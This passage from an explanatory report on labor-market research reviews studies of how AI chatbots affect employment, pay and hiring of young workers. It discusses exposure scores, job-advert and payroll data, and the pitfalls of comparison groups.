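In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with workers who did not. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations by the end of 2024. The estimate of the average effect was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

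The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish results on pay and hours mainly cover people who already had jobs, and in the American records most people with jobs did well too. Surveys of a firm's staff leave out people the firm never hired. The Danish data also end in 2024, before the American gap reached its current size and before agents could do long tasks on their own. Strict employment law probably does not explain the small Danish effects, because Danish employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily.

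Researchers using other American data also disagree. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau (2026) studied official records of hiring by age and industry and found that hiring of young people fell in exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline seems to have begun earlier. The records cover far more of the workforce than ADP's, but they do not include occupations, so an accountant and a cleaner at the same bank count as equally exposed. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure. Hiring of beginners could still have fallen in those sectors, because a growing sector can employ fewer of them.

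### Whether task information improves prediction

A task score is useful in an employment study if it helps predict which occupations will shrink. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, some of which use abilities or Copilot conversations instead of the 2023 labels. On every measure, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by 10–13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Scores that differ for economists or accountants can therefore still produce the same broad result, because sorting hundreds of occupations into five groups hides many differences in how individual occupations are scored.

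Predicting what will happen to particular occupations is harder. Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro (2025) tested a range of published scores against unemployment risk in each occupation. As Lund and colleagues report, no single score predicted it well. A combination of five scores, weighted towards the most informative, explained 29.8% of the differences between occupations. Adding this combination to information on education, skills and region raised the explained share by 18 percentage points to 75.5%.

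By subtraction, education, skills and region alone explained about 57% of the variation, roughly twice as much as the AI scores did. They are therefore more useful than the AI scores if only one kind of information can be used, but using both is better still. Some of the combined score's advantage over single scores is also to be expected, because researchers who choose weights to suit their data can usually match or beat any one score on those data. A harder test would be to fix the weights now and see whether they predict unemployment in 2027.

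Dominski and Lee compared American survey data from late 2022 and early 2023 with data from two years later, using their index, which updates its scores as AI improves. In occupations that scored 10 points higher, employment fell by 5.6–8.5 percentage points more, people worked 0.31 fewer hours in their main job, and the share of full-time workers fell by 0.93 points more. The losses were largest where AI could do complex reasoning and problem-solving.

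These losses are much larger than the gap in the payroll records for workers of all ages, where employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only two points less than the average, and over a longer period. The two studies use different scores, and the household survey has few respondents in each detailed occupation, which makes its estimates noisy. Dominski and Lee's result supports updating scores, but the size of the effect needs confirmation from larger data sets.

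Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey (2026) found that AI's effect on an occupation depends on which of its tasks AI can do. They used the 2023 β scores and hundreds of millions of job adverts from 39 countries. Adverts for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1%, but wages stagnated and jobs were lost only in occupations where AI takes over the harder tasks, not in those where it takes over the easier ones.

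The result on wages fits Autor and Thompson's theory, but the result on jobs does not, since they expect employment to grow when AI takes over the harder tasks. The theory assumes that customers buy much more of the work when it becomes cheaper, but they may not have done so, and new workers may need several years to enter. Job adverts are an uncertain measure of either process, because a firm can advertise without hiring and AI has made adverts easier to write. The declines seemed larger in countries with stricter employment protection and smaller in those better prepared for digital technology, but 39 countries are too few to be sure.

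Information about tasks therefore improves prediction most when it describes *how* work changes. This also holds in the payroll study, where automated use of AI predicted young workers' employment but total use did not.

### What a single occupational figure leaves out

Age is the easiest difference to find because payroll records include it, but it only approximates seniority. A 24-year-old may have three years of experience, and a 40-year-old who has just retrained may have none. The official classification counts both a junior who reconciles accounts and a partner who advises clients as accountants. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) used CVs and job adverts to separate junior from senior positions, and found that fewer people entered junior ones.

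Employers also differ, as Hampole and colleagues found when they compared accountants at different companies. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which firms had adopted AI and compared states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least where they use it least. States that use AI heavily also differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have, so this evidence is only suggestive.

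Payroll records also miss changes in work under an unchanged title, like those in Germany after 1979. If a firm renames its bookkeepers "finance associates", the data might show a change of occupation even though their duties stayed the same. About 30% of the payroll sample had no job title, and the researchers filled some of the gaps with the title the same person had in another month. This works only if the person did not change occupation in between.

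More detailed data on tasks would show such changes, but not whether AI caused a change in employment. To judge that, researchers estimate how many people would have had jobs without AI, using a comparison group such as less exposed occupations or people who do not use chatbots.

A comparison group can mislead if AI affects it too. Suppose 100 young people are starting work, and without AI 50 would enter exposed occupations and 50 less exposed ones. Because of AI, five of them take jobs in the less exposed occupations instead. There are now 45 in one group and 55 in the other, and

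shortfall = 1 − (45 / 55) = 18%

This is almost the same as the figure from the payroll data, but nobody is out of work and the exposed group is only 10% smaller than it would have been. Shifts between occupations probably don't explain all of the real shortfall, because total employment of workers aged 22–25 in the sample fell by about 2% while every older age group grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no meaningful change in how often workers moved between more and less exposed occupations. That check misses graduates who would have become software developers but took a less exposed job from the start, because payroll records don't show what they would otherwise have done.
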